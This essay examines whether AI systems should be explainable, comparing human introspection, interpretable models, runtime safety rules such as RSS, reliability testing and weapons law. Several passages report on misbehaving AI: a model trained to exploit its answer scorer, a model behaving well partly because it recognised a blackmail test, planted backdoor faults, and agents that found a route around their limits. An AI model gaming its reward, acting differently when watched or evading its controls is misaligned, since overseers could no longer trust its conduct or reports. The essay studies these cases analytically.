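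People are sometimes right about the causes of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes, and they accept that people answer correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of accuracy in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the reported weights correlated with those inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal.

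But choosing a home from a list of attributes is very different from emergency braking. A driver who brakes in half a second has no such list and no time to weigh one. Her account of why she braked may still be true, but her sincerity is poor evidence that it is.

Kovite suggests that explainable machines could be easier to correct than people. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they had mistaken for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks an algorithm using longer-term data would have estimated the danger more accurately. In Kunduz in 2015, an aircrew asked whether the people outside a building might be civilians. The man on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people must be hostile. The building was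 a hospital, and about 40 civilians died. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to answer such a question with circular reasoning.

Her cases are good evidence about people but not about machines. An image classifier might also have mistaken a sickle for a rifle, and people might have missed the error even if its explanation highlighted the sickle.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

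Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, but nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should likewise give the kind of reasons people give each other, and that demanding an account of their internal workings as well could keep useful systems out of courts and hospitals. Some psychological research supports their diagnosis. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the special worry about algorithms partly to people's mistaken belief that they understand human decisions.

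The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the stricter standard using the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In ordinary terms, the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That explanation is true but useless to an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people have more responsibility for a machine's design than for a brain's because they can inspect and change it far more easily.

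Zerilli's side could answer that the victims' families and the engineers need different explanations, and that only the engineers need the design. But in giving that answer, Zerilli's side would concede that someone should be able to get the design.

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that explaining an action can shape a person's later conduct, even when the explanation is partly invented. A driver who says she braked because she saw a child commits herself to braking for children. Other people can hold her to that commitment, and she has a motive to act accordingly. A tool such as LIME produces a similar explanation, but this has no such effect on the model. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than machines, and it is doubtful how much a commitment can influence a reflex. The manufacturer can also make the commitment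 for the car, by announcing that it brakes for pedestrians and testing every new software version against that promise.

Perhaps the most useful reply is Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but thinks they differ in what stays hidden. What people can't explain about themselves is fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas machines learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. Driving tests rely on this similarity between people. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets her drive, assuming she will recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair or a carnival costume although neither came up in the test. He can't assume this about a neural network that has passed the same test.

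The comparison with people weakens the demand for a complete causal account of every machine decision, but it doesn't show that the evidence used to license a person is enough to license a machine.

### How people answer for fast actions

The law relies mostly on what a driver and others settled beforehand, and not on her insight into her reflexes. She has passed a test, she must obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance, and she may not drive drunk. If she hits someone, a court will look closely at whether she broke any of these rules. A lower speed limit also gives her more time to react.

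Armies do the same with drills and rules of engagement. In a later article, Wood (2026) borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules an autonomous weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control over the policy loop is what matters. The driver's case partly supports him, since nobody supervises her foot. But rules and training make her responsible only because people have good reason to expect her to follow them, and somebody has to give people good reason to expect the same of a machine.

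### Using explanations to find faults in testing

Wood thinks explanations help designers more than operators, and designers also have time to read them. An engineer who tests braking software for six months can spend a morning on a single odd result, but she doesn't know what she is looking for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested whether explanations help in that position. They planted false cues in the training images, such as a written tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that the resulting classifiers depended on them. They then applied three kinds of explanation. One marked the important parts of an image, another measured the influence of concepts a person had named, and the last listed the training images that most affected the result.

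The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially a cue such as blur. A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not which property of those parts mattered, and blur has no outline to recognise. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the students spotted the snow because snow is easy to see. The methods that marked parts of an image also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on a false cue when it didn't. An engineer could therefore miss the real fault and spend weeks on one that didn't exist.

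Casper and colleagues reached a similar result in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They implanted 12 hidden faults in an image classifier, each of which made it give a wrong answer when a certain pattern appeared. They tried 16 methods that mark important parts of an image, and these often failed even on images that contained the pattern. They also tried tools that generate images that the network responds to strongly. These tools suit the engineer's problem better because they don't depend on a collection of test cases, but their success was mixed.

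The most encouraging result comes from language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams the model mentioned earlier, which exploited flaws in the system scoring its answers, without telling them what goal it had been trained to pursue. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so the autoencoders account for only part of their success. The teams also had the advantage of knowing that the model had a hidden goal.

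This result is further evidence against premise B1 of the rejoinder, that explanation tools explain one decision at a time. But the engineer can't treat explanations that reveal no fault as evidence that the car has none, because the most common tools miss faults that nobody suspects.

### Models that people can read

A model is easier to assess if all of it is readable. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough to serve as its own explanation, so people can study its general behavior before anyone uses it.

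The braking software has one such part. Its table of eight scores shows that a moving object with a person-like shape in the car's lane will score 0.90 and make the car brake. A reviewer could read this in a minute and ask whether a sheet of plastic might fit the description.

Cynthia Rudin's case for these models rests on accuracy as well as faithfulness. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or income, people often lose nothing by using a simple model. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts none. This is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used. (Readers can also see at once that the rules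 treat young men and young women differently, and object.)

Readable models can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, but only because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers found the mistake by reading the model. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would not have exposed the mistake, because their records would have shown the same pattern.

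Perception is harder to explain, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built an image classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its top five guesses included the right label 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for an ordinary network of a similar type. That is a considerable loss of accuracy, and the processing within each patch remains opaque.

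ProtoPNet, a network that Rudin helped to develop, compares parts of a bird with parts of birds from its training data and gives explanations of the form "this looks like that". It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was based on. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight changes to a picture could make ProtoPNet match one bird's head to another bird's stomach. The explanation was faithful, because the network did compute that similarity, but nobody reading it would have understood "looks like" in that sense.

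These tests used photographs of everyday objects and birds, so they provide little evidence about emergency braking in the rain. They do suggest that interpretable models lose less accuracy than defenders of black boxes often assume, and that a vision model described as interpretable is less understandable than the term implies.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that Rudin's advice no longer fits many offices, since nobody can replace a language model with a short list of rules. It proposes a "glassbox" in which a language model reads the documents while a Bayesian network does the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the relevant facts, with arrows showing which facts bear on which others and numbers showing how strongly. Experts settle the facts, arrows and numbers before the system handles a case.

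The paper illustrates the design with an imaginary claim for benefits. The language model reports with high confidence that the claimant is unemployed but also finds faint signs of regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and has the language model recheck only the evidence of income. The recheck finds no sign of regular income, and the system puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87. A claimant who disagrees can challenge a particular entry, such as her record of contributions.

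The Bayesian network treats the language model's output as evidence that other information can outweigh. Suppose one in ten unemployed claimants has a regular income, and the language model is four times as likely to output "regular income" for a claimant who has one as for a claimant who doesn't. That output raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the system had accepted the output as fact, the probability would have been 100%.

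This design exists only on paper, and its accuracy has not been tested. Its author acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to turn a language model's output into a sound figure like that "four times". If the language model misses a crucial sentence, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from the wrong facts, and officials may trust the neat record it produces more than they would an answer alone.

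The braking software has the same weakness. Its table is clear, but the figure for how much the plastic looks like a person comes from a neural network that processes camera images. When a readable model relies on an opaque one, people can settle in advance what the system should do about a pedestrian, but not whether it will recognise one.

### Limits that software checks while the system runs

Engineers can also leave the main system opaque and put a simple check around it. The check runs automatically, so it doesn't depend on a person reacting in time.

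Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules for cars, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance a car must keep from the one in front:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. In words, the rear car must have room to stop even if it speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as it can.

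Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s², and will brake at 5 m/s² or more. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}\approx 6.9+0.3+22.2-12.1=17.3\ \text{m}$$

If the gap is shorter, the software must brake, whatever the neural network outputs. A human driver with a response time of 1 second would need about 28 m.

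A computer can do this calculation in well under a millisecond, and a court can repeat it years later. The rule provides a reason that people agreed on before the journey, which most post-hoc explanations do not. But its guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the car ahead is still on dry road, the safe distance rises from 17 m to about 51 m, and software without information about the ice will still allow only 17 m.

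The rule also doesn't stop the car from braking for plastic. It allows the front car to brake at up to 8 m/s², with or without a reason, and makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

The more serious gap concerns objects that the car misidentifies. For a stationary object, $v_f$ is zero and the same figures give a minimum distance of 29.4 m, so anything 25 m ahead is too close. If the check covers every object, the car will brake for the pedestrian but also for every stray plastic bag. If the check excludes objects that the network classifies as harmless, the car will ignore a pedestrian mistaken for a plastic bag. And if the network detects nothing, there is no distance to check. RSS reasonably treats sensing errors as a separate problem, but they were the most important problem in Tempe.

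Limits on software agents can be simpler, since a program can require a person's approval before deleting a folder or sending a payment. These limits fail differently, when an agent finds a route they don't cover, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

Wood recommends limits on where and when a weapon may operate, and on what it may attack. He imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and vibration sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks may still be out. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, however strange its reasoning.

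This last kind of limit is the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on recognising anything. But the commander can protect the farmers only because someone discovered in testing that the weapon confuses tractors with tanks.

### Reliability in place of explanation

If tests establish well enough how often a system fails, perhaps nobody needs to know how it works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends this view for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory but failed in trials. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. He would restrict each system to the task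 it has been validated for.

The argument is persuasive where failures are common enough to count. Fatal car crashes are so rare that counting them takes an enormous amount of driving. If a car has a fatal crash rate of $r$ per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, testers need about $3/r$ miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used the American rate at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance, and engineers would have changed the software many times by then.

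Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Researchers at the taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have in the same places. Waymo was assessing its own product, but few tools for explaining a decision have evidence this good to support them.

The main objection to London is that test conditions differ from conditions of use. In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest x-rays. On new images from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, it scored 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from a third, it scored 0.815. Networks could also identify which hospital an x-ray came from almost perfectly, and since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals, a network could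 improve its score by recognising the hospital rather than the disease. London's restriction would help if "the specific task" included the hospital, but somebody has to recognise that the hospital matters.

A capable language model may also behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity suggested that this recognition was part of why it behaved well in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, although its behaviour alone would have looked flawless. The explanation helped people judge how far to trust the reliability figures, so the two kinds of evidence can sometimes be used together.

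### Explainability as a condition for weapons

The difference between testing and use is extreme in war, because the enemy will try to create conditions that the weapon's designers didn't foresee. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to conduct a weapons review before deploying a new weapon, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

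Article 36, a campaign group named after that provision, wants the law to require explainability. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the group argues that when nobody can understand how a weapon functions, it is hard to predict its effects or hold anyone accountable for them. A legal requirement of explicability would prohibit some ways of functioning altogether and give reviewers a standard for the rest. How much it would prohibit depends on how "explicable" is defined. Few weapons that use deep learning would pass if it means that someone can trace how the network recognised a tank, but Wood's anti-tank weapon might pass if it means that operators know what the weapon attacks and when it fails.

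Scott Sullivan, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the laws of war already depend on explanations. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants by an honest judgement of the facts, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions such as verifying the target. A commander who doesn't know why a system recommended a target can't do these things properly. The argument is convincing for software that nominates targets for a person to approve, but less so for a missile defence system on a ship at sea, where the commander can make most of the judgement before switching it on.

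Sullivan also describes governments losing interest in explainability. NATO's first AI strategy listed it among its principles, but the revised version set no goals for achieving it. The declaration on military AI that the United States and others adopted in 2023 doesn't mention explainability. It calls for transparent and auditable methods, data, design procedures and documentation. A reviewer could inspect all of these and still not know why the finished system selects one vehicle and ignores another.

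The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, is closer to Wood's position than to Sullivan's. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing and requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intended. As Wood quotes it, they must also be "readily understandable to trained operators" and provide "transparent feedback on system status". A display showing that the weapon is armed and what it is tracking would do much to meet these conditions, even if it gave no reason for the weapon's choice of target.

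William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former legal adviser to the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can replace an explanation. He worries that a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results, as the pneumonia model could have done. He also thinks people can identify and learn from human errors, which may be impossible with an opaque system's errors. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments weaken that contrast, because a soldier's account of his mistake may be invented. However, an army can still retrain him without an accurate account.

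Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and doesn't conclude that unexplained systems are unlawful. He thinks states may need to set a threshold for each kind of use. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require absolute confidence, while other military uses of force would probably require a high or very high level. To test a system against its threshold, he says, testers must have a complete list of everything that can make it go wrong, including enemy hacking and deception by the system itself. But no tester can know that such a list is complete, and the faults planted by Adebayo's and Casper's teams show how easily the available tools can miss a fault.

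Diplomats have been negotiating similar language at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Their 2025 draft, as Wood quotes it, requires the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The draft is not binding, and the group works by consensus, so a single state can block it. Its wording covers a weapon's effects, not its internal workings. A commander who sent the anti-tank weapon to a stretch of desert could explain why it destroyed a tank there without knowing anything about its neural network. If it destroyed a school bus, he probably couldn't explain why, and the draft would have required him to foresee that before he launched it.
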